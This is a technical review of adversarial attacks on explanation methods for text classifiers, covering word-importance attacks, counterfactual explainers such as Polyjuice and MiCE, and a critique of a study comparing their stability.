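In TextAttack's terms, an attack on an explainer uses the same transformation as an attack on a classifier, but the goal is to change the explanation, and keeping the classifier's decision the same becomes a constraint. An attack on a classifier can stop once the decision flips, but an explanation can always change a little more, so the attacker needs a stopping rule, such as a limit on the number of replaced words. The attacker must also run the explainer, as well as the classifier, on every candidate that passes the filters.

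Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues (2022), in *Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers*, built such an attack against word-importance explanations, which give each word a number for its influence on the decision. Their algorithm, TextExplanationFooler, works as follows:

1. Blank out each word in turn and measure how much the importance numbers change. Start with the words that change them most.
2. Skip stop words such as "the". For any other word, fetch the 15 nearest neighbours in the counter-fitted space and drop those with a different part of speech.
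3. Try each remaining neighbour. Discard it if the predicted class changes.
4. Keep the neighbour that makes the new importance numbers least like the original ones, provided it beats the best result so far.
5. Move to the next word, and stop when the share of replaced words reaches a set maximum.

The attack maximises the distance $1-\frac{r+1}{2}$, where $r$ is the Pearson correlation between the two explanations' lists of numbers. This distance is 0 for identical explanations and 1 for exactly opposed ones. Over five datasets, six kinds of classifier and three explanation methods, the attack lowered the correlation more than random synonym replacement did. Randomising only the choice of synonym weakened the attack more than randomising only the order in which words were replaced. The altered texts also worked, though less strongly, against classifiers and explanation methods they had not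 been optimised for.

Some of this may not count as a semantic attack. In the paper's leading example, a news report about Romania offering an air base keeps its class, with the classifier's confidence going from 0.99 to 0.97, and the correlation falls to −0.07. But one of the replacements turns "Rumsfeld" into "Clinton", which the part-of-speech filter allows because both are proper nouns. The report is now about a different politician, so its explanation should change. Ivankay and colleagues also list the most frequent replacements, which include "cinematographic" for "movie" and "wicked" for "bad". Sentence similarity stayed above 0.7 in most cases, a much lower threshold than the 0.98 that Morris and colleagues needed for human approval, though the comparison is rough because different encoders produce different scales.

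In *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, Burger, Chen and Le (2023) attacked LIME, a popular explainer that deletes random words from a text, records the classifier's predictions, and fits a simple model whose weights serve as the explanation. Because the deletions are random, LIME can give two different explanations of the same unaltered text. Burger and colleagues measured this noise first, since ignoring it would mean counting it as part of the attack's effect.

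The XAIFooler attack minimises the similarity between the explanations of the original and altered texts under four constraints: the decision stays the same, the sentences stay similar, at most about a tenth of the words change (or three words, if that is more), and the most important words in the original explanation still appear in the new one. Without the last constraint, the attacker could replace the most important word, which would automatically remove it from the explanation and make the result uninformative.

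In one XAIFooler example, a patient describes a rash that "gets" worse in winter and needs moisturising "regularly", and also mentions joint pain. XAIFooler replaces the quoted words with "becomes" and "consistently", and few readers would object to either replacement. The classifier still predicts peptic ulcers, but "joint" falls from third to eleventh place in the explanation's ranking.

Averaged over three datasets and three classifiers, the attack moved the top words more than twice as far in the ranking as LIME's own randomness did. Fewer words dropped out of the top ranks than this might suggest. For film reviews and a BERT classifier, 83 percent of the top five words stayed in the top five with the text unaltered, and 72 percent stayed after the attack. LIME's randomness therefore accounted for 17 of the 28 points lost, which would all have been attributed to the attack without this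 baseline. Sentence similarity was around 0.9, better than in most synonym attacks, but this is again an automatic score. The attack was also slow, taking over nine minutes for an average film review with one of the classifiers.

Burger and colleagues classify the earlier attack, TextExplanationFooler, as white-box, meaning that it needs access to the model's internals, while Ivankay and colleagues call it black-box. They differ on whether to count the access that the explanation method needs. The attack itself uses only predictions and explanations, but two of the three explanation methods it targeted compute gradients inside the network.

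### A restaurant review in the loop

The earlier example of slow service and small portions is invented, as is the behaviour of the classifier and the explainer described here. The review reads "The service was slow and the portions were small." The classifier marks it negative, and the explainer returns "The service was quick and the portions were small," which the classifier marks positive.

The attacker blanks out one word at a time and reruns the explainer. Blanking "slow" has the largest effect, because the explainer then rewrites the portions. So the attacker starts with "slow" and tries five replacements.

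| Replacement | Filters | Decision | What the explainer changes | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| quick | Fails: too distant in the counter-fitted space | Not tested | Not tested | Discard |
| slowly | Fails: adverb | Not tested | Not tested | Discard |
| unhurried | Passes | Positive | Not tested | Discard |
| tardy | Passes | Negative | "tardy" to "quick" | Discard |
| sluggish | Passes | Negative | "small" to "generous" | Keep |

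"Unhurried" would have succeeded as an attack on the classifier, but here it breaks a constraint, and a reader might take it as praise anyway. "Tardy" doesn't change the advice. With "sluggish", the explainer returns "The service was sluggish and the portions were generous," so changing one word in nine changed the advice. If an attacker also wants the advice about larger portions to be true for the original review, they would still have to check that the classifier accepts "slow" together with "generous".

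The example also shows a difficulty that word-importance attacks do not have in this form. A counterfactual text copies most of its input, which can include the attacker's synonym. Suppose the review were longer, and the explainer changed it to describe better service but left the synonym elsewhere in the text. The two counterfactuals would differ by that synonym even though the advice was identical. When the explainer makes the same edit to both inputs, the counterfactuals differ about as much as the inputs do, so the stability ratio is about 1. Showing that an attack redirected the advice therefore requires comparing the edits or finding a ratio well above 1. If the explainer has random steps, it also requires a baseline like the one for LIME.

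### Images, tables and graphs

For images, the counterpart of a synonym is a change to something the decision should not depend on, such as the lighting in a photograph. A generative model can make it. Swain and colleagues do this for attacks on classifiers, using an autoencoder, a pair of networks in which an encoder $E$ compresses the image to a latent vector $z=E(x)$ and a decoder $D$ rebuilds an image from it. They perturb $z$ instead of the pixels. Moving the decision into the constraints, as with text, gives an attack on an explainer:

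$$\max_{\delta}\; d\big(A(D(z)),\,A(D(z+\delta))\big)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \|\delta\|\le\epsilon,\;\; \hat y(D(z+\delta))=\hat y(D(z)).$$

The comparison starts from the rebuilt image $D(z)$ because the autoencoder loses some detail, and that loss could alter the explanation by itself.

A small step in the latent space can change an image's meaning. Swain and colleagues found that perturbed images often turned into convincing members of another class, so the classifier's new prediction was correct. They reduced the problem by training the latent layer to separate the classes. Which attributes are safe to edit also depends on the task. Making a face look ten years older should not affect a classifier that detects glasses, but it changes the correct prediction for one that estimates age.

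A brief search found no published attack of this kind on an explainer that returns counterfactual images. Most work that combines the two subjects instead uses an attack on the classifier to produce the explanation. *Adversarial Counterfactual Visual Explanations* (Jeanneret, Simon and Jurie, 2023) passes an adversarial attack through a diffusion model, an image generator, so that the resulting change is something a person can recognise rather than noise. *Unifying Image Counterfactuals and Feature Attributions with Latent-Space Adversarial Attacks* (Goldwasser and Hooker, 2025) runs the attack on a compressed representation of the image for the same reason. The search also found no such attack for graphs, such as networks of linked accounts or papers. *ATEX-CF* (2026) is the closest, but it borrows techniques for adding misleading links and uses them to build better counterfactuals.

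In a table of numbers, a change keeps the meaning if it gives a plausible description of the same person, with columns that agree with one another. Lowering someone's recorded age by five years, for example, must not leave them with a work history that begins in childhood, and monthly income has to match annual income. Artelt and colleagues added Gaussian noise to every feature separately, which ignores these relationships, so their results are more about nearby numbers than equivalent descriptions. *On the Robustness of Sparse Counterfactual Explanations to Adverse Perturbations* is somewhat more realistic because it annotates each feature in five standard datasets with the changes that make sense for it. However, its perturbations test whether advice still works after bad luck, not whether an explainer gives equivalent applicants the same advice.

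Tabular data also makes it harder to tell when a change in the explanation is a fault. "Sluggish" and "slow" mean the same thing, but incomes of £30,000 and £30,500 are different facts, even though the amounts are close. *Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* therefore leaves it to the application whether counterfactuals should stay the same after a slight change in the input or reflect it.

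## How do Polyjuice and MiCE write a counterfactual text?

Unlike the invented explainer in the restaurant example, Polyjuice and MiCE are real, and El Zini and Awad attacked both. They credit Polyjuice's better results to its latent representations, so it matters whether Polyjuice searches a latent space at all. Both explainers rewrite text with a language model, but they use the target classifier at very different points.

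### Polyjuice

Wu, Ribeiro and colleagues (2021) built *Polyjuice* as a general-purpose tool for producing variations on a sentence. They further trained GPT-2, which writes by predicting one word after another, on 186,451 pairs of similar sentences. Some pairs came from film reviews that people had rewritten to reverse the sentiment. Others were paraphrases, or sentences that happened to resemble each other. Polyjuice therefore learned edits that keep the meaning as well as edits that reverse it.

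Every training example has the same format: the original sentence, a control code naming the kind of edit, the sentence again with blanks where the edit goes, and the words that fill the blanks. There are eight codes:

- negation
- quantifier, which changes a number or amount
- lexical, which replaces one word or noun phrase
- resemantic, which replaces a short phrase
- insert
- delete
- shuffle, which moves or swaps phrases
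- restructure, which changes the grammar, for example from passive to active

A user can supply as much of this format as they like. If they supply only a review, Polyjuice supplies the code, the blanks and the new words. Training with the codes raised the share of prompts that produced a negation from 5 to 47 percent, but for quantifiers the share rose only from 50 to 56 percent.

Some combinations of codes and blanks produce nonsense. To filter it out, Wu and colleagues score the original and edited sentences with GPT-2 and discard the edit if its log-probability is more than 10 points lower than the original's. They suggest a stricter limit for fully automated uses. Crowd workers judged that 76 to 86 percent of the outputs, depending on the dataset, were probably written by a native speaker.

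Polyjuice generates its sentences without using the classifier. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) calls this generation "detached from the model" and explains that Polyjuice becomes an explainer only when someone runs the classifier on the finished sentences and keeps those that change its prediction most. Polyjuice has no control code for making a review positive, and many of its edits leave the correct label unchanged. Wu and colleagues had people label the outputs and discarded 40 to 63 percent of them for this reason, depending on the task.

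Polyjuice selects surprising edits as explanations, where changing a supposedly unimportant word alters the prediction a great deal or changing an important word barely alters it. Thirteen graduate students tried to predict the classifier's decision on these edited sentences and were wrong 45 percent of the time, which is close to guessing. This is good evidence that the sentences provide information that word-importance scores don't. The study did not test whether Polyjuice finds the smallest edit that changes a decision, which is what recourse needs.

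The person running Polyjuice determines much of the explanation by choosing where to put the blanks and how to rank the candidates. *Flexible text generation for counterfactual fairness probing* (2022), for example, generated 16 candidates per text, half of them with blanks placed on words that referred to a sensitive attribute. It then filtered and ranked the candidates, and reran the process up to five times if none was valid. A user who made different choices with the same generator would have a different explainer.

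*TIGTEC* (2023) objects that Polyjuice must be trained on real counterfactual pairs, which do not exist for every classification task. The objection is only partly right, since Wu and colleagues left data related to their test tasks out of training and still got mostly fluent sentences. But they suspect that Polyjuice lacks the domain knowledge to find the edits that matter most.

### MiCE

Ross, Marasović and Peters (2020), in *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)*, start from the classifier and a specific alternative decision. They edit the text with T5, a language model that can fill in missing stretches of text, and train it separately for each classifier.

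The training uses texts from the classifier's own training data. For each text, MiCE computes how sensitive the classifier's score is to each word,

$$g_i=\big\|\nabla_{e_i} f_y(x)\big\|_1,$$

where $e_i$ is the vector that encodes word $i$ and $f_y(x)$ is the score for label $y$. It hides the 20 to 55 percent of words with the largest $g_i$, puts the label in front of the text, and trains the editor to restore what is missing. The hidden words tend to be the ones most closely tied to the label, so the editor learns which words go with "positive" and which with "negative".

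To explain a negative review, MiCE puts the label "positive" in front and searches for an edit:

1. Rank the words of the review by their gradients and hide a share of the highest-ranked ones.
2. Have the editor fill the gaps in 15 different ways, and run the classifier on each result.
3. Adjust the share by binary search between 0 and 55 percent, testing four values in all. The aim is to hide just enough words to change the decision.
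4. Keep the three edited texts with the highest probability of the desired label. This is a beam search with a beam width of three.
5. Stop if one of them changes the decision. Otherwise edit those three again, for at most three rounds.

Every round after the first produces 3 × 4 × 15 = 180 candidate texts. Finding one edit for an average film review takes about 15 seconds. The editor fills gaps by random sampling, so two runs on the same review can return different counterfactuals.

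On 5,000 film reviews from the IMDB dataset, MiCE changed the decision every time and altered 17.3 percent of the words on average. On newsgroup posts with six possible topics, it succeeded in 99.2 percent of cases and altered 26.1 percent of the words. On multiple-choice reading questions, it succeeded in 91.5 percent of cases and altered 33.1 percent of the words.

Ross and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributes. The share of words changed in film reviews rose to 25.7 percent when they hid random words during training, and to 36.0 percent when they skipped the training. Even then, MiCE changed the classifier's decision in more than 99 percent of reviews. Repeated guessing is enough to find some counterfactual, and the classifier's gradients and the labels mainly reduce how much of the text changes.

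MiCE's edits are small but may not be the smallest possible, and Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to change the classifier's decision. They also compared MiCE with people on 76 reviews where both edits changed the decision. MiCE changed 17.9 percent of the words and people changed 14.9 percent, but MiCE altered only about 30 percent of the words that people had altered. These reviews therefore had at least two valid counterfactuals of similar size in largely different places. An explainer is most likely to switch from one counterfactual to another under these conditions.

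Some MiCE edits are informative about the classifier but useless as advice. In one film review, MiCE changes the rating from 7/10 to 4/10, and the classifier switches to negative although the text is still full of praise. A business seeking recourse would learn from this edit that it needs higher ratings, but not how to get them.

### One review through both

The following outputs and decisions are invented to illustrate the two procedures. The review is again "The service was slow and the portions were small," which the classifier marks negative.

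Suppose a user asks Polyjuice for one sentence under each of four control codes.

| Control code | Output | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle | The portions were slow and the service was small. | Fails the fluency filter |
| Delete | The service was slow. | Negative |
| Resemantic | The service was worth the wait and the portions were small. | Negative |
| Lexical | The service was quick and the portions were small. | Positive |

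A user who wants the decision to change keeps the last sentence. Under Wu and colleagues' rule, the third sentence might be the better choice because it replaces an important word with praise without changing the decision.

MiCE first uses the gradients to rank the words, with "slow" first and "small" second. The binary search starts halfway, at 27.5 percent, which is about two of the nine words. The editor receives the label "positive" and the text "The service was ___ and the portions were ___." One of its 15 versions has quick service and generous portions, and the classifier labels it positive. The search then halves the percentage, to about one word, and hides only "slow". The editor fills the blank with "quick", which still changes the classifier's decision. Hiding any less would leave no blank to fill, so MiCE returns "The service was quick and the portions were small."

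Both explainers return the same sentence here, but Polyjuice generated it before the classifier was run. MiCE used the classifier's gradients to choose which word to replace. If "small" had ranked first, MiCE would probably have changed the description of the portions instead.

### Does Polyjuice search a latent space?

Polyjuice uses a latent space but does not search it. Its GPT-2 model encodes the words it has read as vectors and computes the probabilities of the next word from them. A search would have to try different vectors and compare the results, and no step in Wu and colleagues' procedure does that. The outputs stay close to the original because the training pairs were close, and any selection takes place among finished sentences. Wu and colleagues do use a sentence encoder to prepare the training data, where it helps decide which control code describes a pair with several edits.

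This is largely true of MiCE too, since T5 also encodes text as vectors. MiCE uses vectors more directly than Polyjuice does, because it calculates gradients with respect to the classifier's word vectors. It uses the gradients only to decide which words to hide and never changes the vectors.

Later descriptions differ on whether Polyjuice and MiCE edit the text itself. *Interpretation of Black Box NLP Models* (2022) says both explainers alter the text's representation instead, which neither original paper supports. *TIGTEC* is more accurate. It groups Polyjuice with another method that uses a large language model, but describes Polyjuice as a fine-tuned GPT-2 and only the other method as learning perturbations in a latent space. If Polyjuice does hold up better under attack, the reason cannot be that it searches a latent space.

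### Two explainers that do optimise vectors

GYC, which Madaan, Padhi and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Generate Your Counterfactuals*, also uses GPT-2 but leaves its weights unchanged. It alters the internal vectors that GPT-2 stores for the text so far. GYC first adjusts these vectors until GPT-2 would reproduce the original review, which gives it a starting point in the latent space. It then adjusts them further so that the generated text gets the desired decision. The whole process maximises

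$$\lambda_p\mathcal{L}_p+\lambda_r\mathcal{L}_r+\lambda_H\mathcal{L}_H,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_p$ is the log-probability of the original text, $\mathcal{L}_r$ rewards the desired decision, and $\mathcal{L}_H$ rewards variety among the outputs. The weights $\lambda_r$ and $\lambda_H$ stay at zero until GPT-2 can reproduce the review. If the classifier can process GPT-2's word scores directly, its gradients guide the change. If it accepts only finished text, GYC generates samples and learns from the rewards they earn.

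One of Madaan and colleagues' examples turns "I am very disappointed with the service" into "I am very pleased to get a good service." On Yelp reviews of at most 15 words, about 70 percent of the outputs received a different label. Longer texts are a problem because reconstructing them takes a lot of computation.

Pope and Fern (2021), in *Text Counterfactuals via Latent Optimization and Shapley-Guided Search*, present CLOSS, which optimises the vectors that the classifier itself uses for the words. With $E=(e_1,\dots,e_n)$ for the original vectors and $E'$ for the altered ones, it minimises

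$$\mathrm{CE}\big(M(E'),y'\big)+\sum_j |e'_j-e_j|.$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is large when the classifier $M$ gives the desired label $y'$ a low probability. The second term favours changing few vectors. The objective is close to Wachter and colleagues', but uses word vectors instead of features such as incomes and ages.

The optimised vectors may not correspond to any words, so CLOSS uses a language model to turn them into 30 candidate words for each position. It then estimates each candidate's Shapley value, which is the word's average contribution when combined with other substitutions. A beam search uses these values to build the final text. *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers* (2024) groups CLOSS with MiCE as a substitution method, a label that fits this last stage but not the initial optimisation.

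Pope and Fern measured the effect of CLOSS's latent optimisation by removing it and taking candidate words directly from the language model. On short film reviews with a RoBERTa classifier, the failure rate rose from 4.2 to 7.3 percent. The share of altered text hardly changed, and the sentences became more natural as measured by GPT-2. Pope and Fern suggest that optimisation can push the vectors into regions that don't correspond to any text the language model was trained on. Removing the Shapley values did more harm, raising the failure rate to 9.4 percent and the share of altered text from 3.1 to 5.7 percent. The search over words therefore contributes more to CLOSS's success than the search over vectors does.

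| | Polyjuice | MiCE | GYC | CLOSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the classifier take part in generation? | No, only in selection afterwards | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Are its gradients used? | No | Yes, to choose the words to hide | Yes, if the classifier allows it | Yes, to move the vectors and shortlist positions |
| What does the search run over? | Finished sentences | Words | Vectors | Vectors, then words |
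| How much text changes? | About 25% of words | 17% to 33% of words | No comparable figure | About 3% of tokens |

The percentages in the last row can't be used to rank the explainers because they were measured under different conditions. The Polyjuice figure covers edits to single sentences with randomly placed blanks, whether or not any decision changed. The CLOSS figure covers only successful edits, capped at 15 percent, to texts averaging roughly 40 to 60 words. MiCE edited much longer reviews and could hide more than half of the text at once.

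MiCE, GYC and CLOSS are hill-climbing explainers in the broad sense because they start from the input and improve a counterfactual step by step. Polyjuice does not work this way. Replacing a word in the review with a synonym can redirect MiCE by changing the order in which the gradients rank the words. Polyjuice does not use gradients to rank words, but a synonym can still change what GPT-2 writes and which of its sentences pass the selection.

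## What happened when Polyjuice and MiCE were attacked?

El Zini and Awad describe their experiment as the first semantic adversarial attack on recourse methods for text. They altered restaurant reviews while trying to keep the meaning, gave the original and altered reviews to Polyjuice and MiCE, and compared the resulting counterfactuals. Polyjuice's counterfactuals changed less than MiCE's. Almost all the results appear only as plots, so the paper gives few numbers for the size of this difference.

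### The reviews and the explainers

El Zini and Awad considered only explainers with open source code. They left out a third, ContrXT, because it explains a classifier's overall behaviour instead of single decisions, so their measures did not apply. They trained Polyjuice and MiCE on IMDB film reviews and tested them on restaurant reviews, with 977 validation instances. For some results they split the reviews by foil class, the class that the counterfactual should reach. A negative review has a positive foil, and this is the change a restaurant would want advice on.

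The switch from films to restaurants may have affected the explainers differently. MiCE's editor was trained on film reviews, so it might use the vocabulary of film criticism when editing a restaurant review, whereas Polyjuice is normally trained on a wider mix of sentences. El Zini and Awad judged how typical a counterfactual was by comparing it with real restaurant reviews, so MiCE could have looked worse just because of its wording. They didn't repeat the test on film reviews, which would have shown whether it did.

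### Proximity and density

El Zini and Awad use "faithfulness" to cover three properties: proximity, connectedness and stability. The word usually refers to how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does, and none of the three properties measures that directly. They took the properties from *Issues with post-hoc counterfactual explanations* (Laugel, Lesot and colleagues, 2019). *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data* (Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci, 2019) had already used "counterfactual faithfulness" for proximity and connectedness, without stability.

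All three properties need a distance between texts, for which El Zini and Awad use the cosine similarity of GPT-2 vectors. They presumably subtracted the similarity from 1, since identical texts have the highest similarity but the lowest distance. They do not state this step, but they later treat low values as a sign of stability, which only makes sense for a distance. The invented examples below assume the subtraction.

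For an input $x$, its counterfactual $c$ and the set $X^{\text{foil}}$ of real texts in the foil class, they define proximity as

$$P(c)=\frac{d(x,c)}{\min_{g\in X^{\text{foil}}} d(x,g)}.$$

Suppose $x$ is a negative review, its counterfactual lies 0.10 away, and the nearest real positive review lies 0.20 away. Then $P(c)=0.5$. A low score means the edit was small compared with the distance to the nearest real positive review.

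Laugel and colleagues used the name "proximity" for a different measure. They find the real example $g_0$ nearest to the counterfactual $c$ in its class, then divide $d(c,g_0)$ by the distance from $g_0$ to its own nearest neighbour in that class. If $g_0$ is 0.12 from $c$ but only 0.04 from the nearest other positive review, the score is 3, so the counterfactual is three times as isolated as the real review. A counterfactual can therefore be a small edit and still be an unusual text. In a test on measurements of iris flowers, they explained one flower's classification with two explainers and got scores of 0.82 and 12.98. El Zini and Awad describe proximity in words as the distance from the counterfactual to the closest real text with the same label, which fits this older measure better than their own formula.

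Their second measure of proximity, local reachability density, comes closer to the original idea:

$$\mathrm{LRD}_k(c)=\left(\sum_{g\in N_k(c)\cap X^{\text{foil}}}\frac{\mathrm{RD}(c,g)}{|N_k(c)|}\right)^{-1}.$$

Here $N_k(c)$ is the set of the $k$ texts nearest to $c$, and the reachability distance $\mathrm{RD}(c,g)$ is the larger of $d(c,g)$ and the "$k$-distance" of $c$. El Zini and Awad define the $k$-distance as the distance to the closest neighbour, which is never more than $d(c,g)$, so $\mathrm{RD}(c,g)$ equals $d(c,g)$. If the three nearest texts are all positive reviews at distances of 0.12, 0.15 and 0.18, the average distance is 0.15 and the density is 1/0.15, or about 6.7.

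A density is hard to interpret without comparing it with the densities nearby, so the local outlier factor, a standard score, divides the average density around a point's neighbours by the density around the point itself. If the neighbours in the example have an average density of 20, the factor is 3 and the counterfactual looks like an outlier. El Zini and Awad plot the percentage of counterfactuals that are outliers for different values of $k$, but do not give the cut-off they used.

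### Connectedness

Two texts are $\epsilon$-connected if the classifier gives them the same label and a chain of texts with that label links them, with every step shorter than $\epsilon$. El Zini and Awad look for such chains with the clustering algorithm DBSCAN, set so that two texts are enough to form a cluster. The counterfactual in the example is 0.12 away from the nearest positive review, so it is unconnected with $\epsilon=0.05$ but joins that review's cluster with $\epsilon=0.15$.

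Laugel and colleagues introduced this property to catch counterfactuals that lie in a pocket of the input space where the classifier assigns the desired label but had no training data. A counterfactual meets their criterion if it connects to any real example of its own class. They set up a flower classifier that they knew would create such pockets, and 17.8 percent of the counterfactuals for it were unconnected.

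El Zini and Awad ask instead whether a counterfactual connects to the original review. Under their definition, it never should, because every text in a connecting chain must have the same label, and a valid counterfactual has a different label from the original. Yet they report that about half or more of the counterfactuals were connected. They may have measured connections to real reviews with the counterfactual's label, as Laugel and colleagues did, or allowed chains of texts with different labels. They also plot connectedness against a number of neighbours, $k$, that does not appear in their definition.

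### The stability ratio

The third property is input robustness, with a limit on the stability ratio:

$$\max_{x'\in B(x,\epsilon)}\frac{d(A(x),A(x'))}{d(x,x')}<\epsilon_2,$$

where $B(x,\epsilon)$ contains all texts within $\epsilon$ of $x$. If two reviews lie 0.05 apart and their counterfactuals 0.40 apart, the ratio is 0.40/0.05 = 8.

The choice between distance and similarity matters most here. The same two reviews have a similarity of 0.95, and their counterfactuals have a similarity of 0.60. Dividing the second by the first gives 0.63, which would make a very unstable explainer look stable.

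### Results before the attack

Polyjuice's proximity scores were mostly below 0.2, and MiCE's tended to be higher. El Zini and Awad treat MiCE's higher scores as better, and call the proximity results inconsistent because Polyjuice did better on outliers. But by their formula, a higher score means that the counterfactual is farther from the input. Polyjuice's low scores therefore mean that its edits were small. Most of its counterfactuals were less than a fifth as far from the original review as the nearest real review of the opposite class was.

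At small $k$, many counterfactuals counted as outliers, especially Polyjuice's. As $k$ grew, Polyjuice's outliers fell to nearly zero, while some of MiCE's remained. The foil class made little difference to the share of outliers. For both explainers, about half of the counterfactuals were connected at small $k$, and this share rose with $k$, more so for Polyjuice. Positive foils had somewhat higher connectedness scores, although the difference was insignificant for MiCE.

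To test stability, El Zini and Awad plotted the distance between counterfactuals against the distance between inputs. The relationship was roughly linear but widely scattered for both explainers, though less so for Polyjuice. They took the slope of a regression line as the stability ratio, observed that it was bounded, and concluded that both explainers are stable.

A slope cannot support that conclusion because the definition requires the largest ratio near each input, while a regression line describes the overall trend. For example, if nine pairs of reviews are at distances of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9, and their counterfactuals are exactly as far apart as the inputs, the slope is 1. Adding the pair from the example above, whose ratio is 8, lowers the slope to 0.82, so the measure improves because the explainer failed badly on one pair. Any regression on a finite number of pairs has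 a bounded slope anyway, unless all the input distances are equal.

*Flexible and Robust Counterfactual Explanations with Minimal Satisfiable Perturbations* defines robustness as an expected value over slightly altered inputs, which suits an institution that wants to treat similar customers alike. The definition that uses a maximum instead is meant to account for attackers.

El Zini and Awad also divided the pairs into three ranges of input distance. Polyjuice was steadier for both foils in the wider ranges, up to a distance of 0.6. Its advantage is least certain in the closest range, below 0.2, which is the most relevant to an attack because its pairs most resemble an original and its paraphrase. In that range, Polyjuice was steadier when the foil was positive, the direction that matters for a restaurant seeking advice, but MiCE seemed steadier when the foil was negative.

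There may also have been few such pairs. *Explaining text classifiers through progressive neighborhood approximation with realistic samples* (2023) reports that natural collections contain too few similar texts to test stability properly, and builds its test sentences from templates. El Zini and Awad don't say where the second review in each pair came from or how many pairs fell into each range.

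El Zini and Awad give numerical averages only for two existing text metrics, neither of which measures the effect of the attack. On BLEU, which measures overlapping word sequences, Polyjuice scored 0.38 and MiCE scored 0.32. On Self-BERT, Polyjuice scored 0.95 and MiCE scored 0.92. El Zini and Awad interpret both results as a slight advantage for Polyjuice. But they had described Self-BERT as a measure of diversity that compares counterfactuals with one another, and by that description a higher score means less variety.

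### Results under the attack

El Zini and Awad then altered the restaurant reviews with perturbations "based on semantic similarity", citing the toolkit TextAttack, and ran both explainers on the altered reviews. They repeated the outlier and connectedness measurements and compared each new counterfactual with the one for the original review.

The share of outliers did not change for Polyjuice but rose for MiCE, so MiCE's counterfactuals became less typical of real reviews. Connectedness stayed the same for both, but this result is hard to use because it is unclear what the connectedness score measured.

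The comparison of counterfactuals is the most direct evidence on input robustness. For a sample of 300 reviews, El Zini and Awad plotted the similarity between the counterfactuals for the original and altered reviews against the similarity between the reviews themselves. Polyjuice's pairs of counterfactuals were more similar than MiCE's. The plots cover input similarities from about 0.6 to 1, so some altered reviews may not have kept their meaning. No human readers checked them, and automatic scores are a poor guide, as Morris and colleagues found for synonym attacks.

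El Zini and Awad credit Polyjuice's results to its latent representations and to a search that doesn't use gradient descent. Earlier in the paper, they explain why both Polyjuice and MiCE seemed stable by describing them as non-gradient methods. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* points out that MiCE relies on the classifier's gradient, so the earlier description does not fit it.

### Did the classifier's decision stay the same?

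An attack on the explainer requires the classifier to make the same decision about the original and altered reviews, but El Zini and Awad do not report checking this. They also do not specify the attack recipe, the target classifier or the limits on the changes.

The missing recipe matters because TextAttack can be used in different ways. Filandrianos, Dervakos and colleagues (2023), in *Counterfactuals of Counterfactuals*, describe it as a collection of adversarial example generators, such as TextFooler, meant to expose a classifier's weaknesses. If El Zini and Awad ran one of these with its usual goal, many of the altered reviews would have flipped the decision, as most did in Morris and colleagues' tests before they tightened the limits. TextAttack can also alter texts for data augmentation, without trying to change any decision. If they used it that way, most decisions probably stayed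 the same, but nobody searched for harmful changes.

Flipped decisions would have hurt MiCE more than Polyjuice. If a synonym makes the classifier mark a negative review as positive, as "unhurried" did in the invented restaurant example, MiCE will edit the text towards negative. The counterfactuals for the original and reworded reviews would then point in opposite directions, which would be correct behaviour. Polyjuice writes its sentences without the classifier, so the flip could affect only which ones are selected afterwards.

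This could account for both of MiCE's bad results. Its counterfactuals would be less similar to the originals, and if El Zini and Awad kept comparing them with real reviews of the original foil class, more would look like outliers. Counting the flipped decisions, or rerunning the test without the reviews where they occurred, would show whether this explains the results.

### Did the counterfactuals change the decision?

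El Zini and Awad also do not report validity, the number of returned texts that changed the classifier's decision. An explainer that returned every review unedited would be useless, but it would have a stability ratio of 1 and a proximity score of 0, the lowest possible.

*A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations* (2022) notes that neither explainer guarantees a valid counterfactual. Polyjuice is more likely to fail, because many of its edits don't change the label. In *Counterfactual Explanations for Domain Specific NLP Systems*, Benoit Cea (2026) compared a new version of MiCE with Polyjuice and reports a difference of more than 99 percent in how often they changed the decision. That figure may not apply to the restaurant reviews, because Polyjuice works on single sentences and does worse with long texts. The result also depends on which outputs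 researchers keep. Filandrianos and colleagues kept the smallest edit that changed the prediction, or the smallest edit overall if none did. El Zini and Awad do not say how they chose which outputs to keep.

Even when both counterfactuals are valid, smaller edits put a tighter limit on how far apart they can be, much as in Artelt and colleagues' bound. If an attack moves a review by 0.05 and the explainer then moves the original and attacked versions by 0.02 each, the two counterfactuals can be at most 0.09 apart. If the explainer moves them by 0.10 each, the limit is 0.25. Cosine distance does not obey this rule exactly, but the tendency is the same. Polyjuice's low proximity scores suggest that it made the smaller edits, so at least part of its advantage may come from changing less of each review. To separate edit size from stability, one could compare only reviews where both explainers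 changed the decision with edits of about the same size.

### No search and no baseline

El Zini and Awad appear to have given both explainers the same altered reviews. They don't describe searching for the wording that would change a counterfactual most, as Ivankay and colleagues did for word-importance explanations. The experiment therefore shows how Polyjuice and MiCE respond to one set of edits, not how much an attacker could change their output. Either explainer might do much worse under a targeted attack, and the ranking might change.

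The study also doesn't compare its attacks with random edits. If random synonyms changed the counterfactuals just as much, the results would show only that the explainers are sensitive to wording in general. An even simpler baseline would be to run each explainer twice on the unaltered review, as Burger and colleagues did with LIME, because MiCE samples randomly and can produce a different counterfactual without any attack.

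The altered reviews are the natural comparison for the outlier result, because an odd synonym copied from a review can make the counterfactual less typical even when the advice is the same. El Zini and Awad do not report how typical the altered reviews were.

El Zini and Awad describe Polyjuice's advantage in robustness as "significant", but their paper contains no significance test, confidence interval or repeated run. They acknowledge that connectedness depends on the reviews available in the validation set. They used only one kind of perturbation and list further attacks on text explainers among their next steps. Some of the missing details may be in the software and data archives listed in the paper's publication record.

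### Has anyone repeated the experiment?

A search found no replication. The closest follow-up is by Filandrianos and colleagues, who tested Polyjuice, MiCE and TextFooler by feeding each one's output back to it as a new input. The idea is that the original review gives a known solution on the way back. If an explainer makes a negative review positive by changing two words, the smallest edit that makes it negative again can't need more than two, because restoring the original words would do. They define inconsistency as the excess,

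$$\mathrm{inc}(x)=\max\big(0,\;d(A(A(x)),A(x))-d(A(x),x)\big),$$

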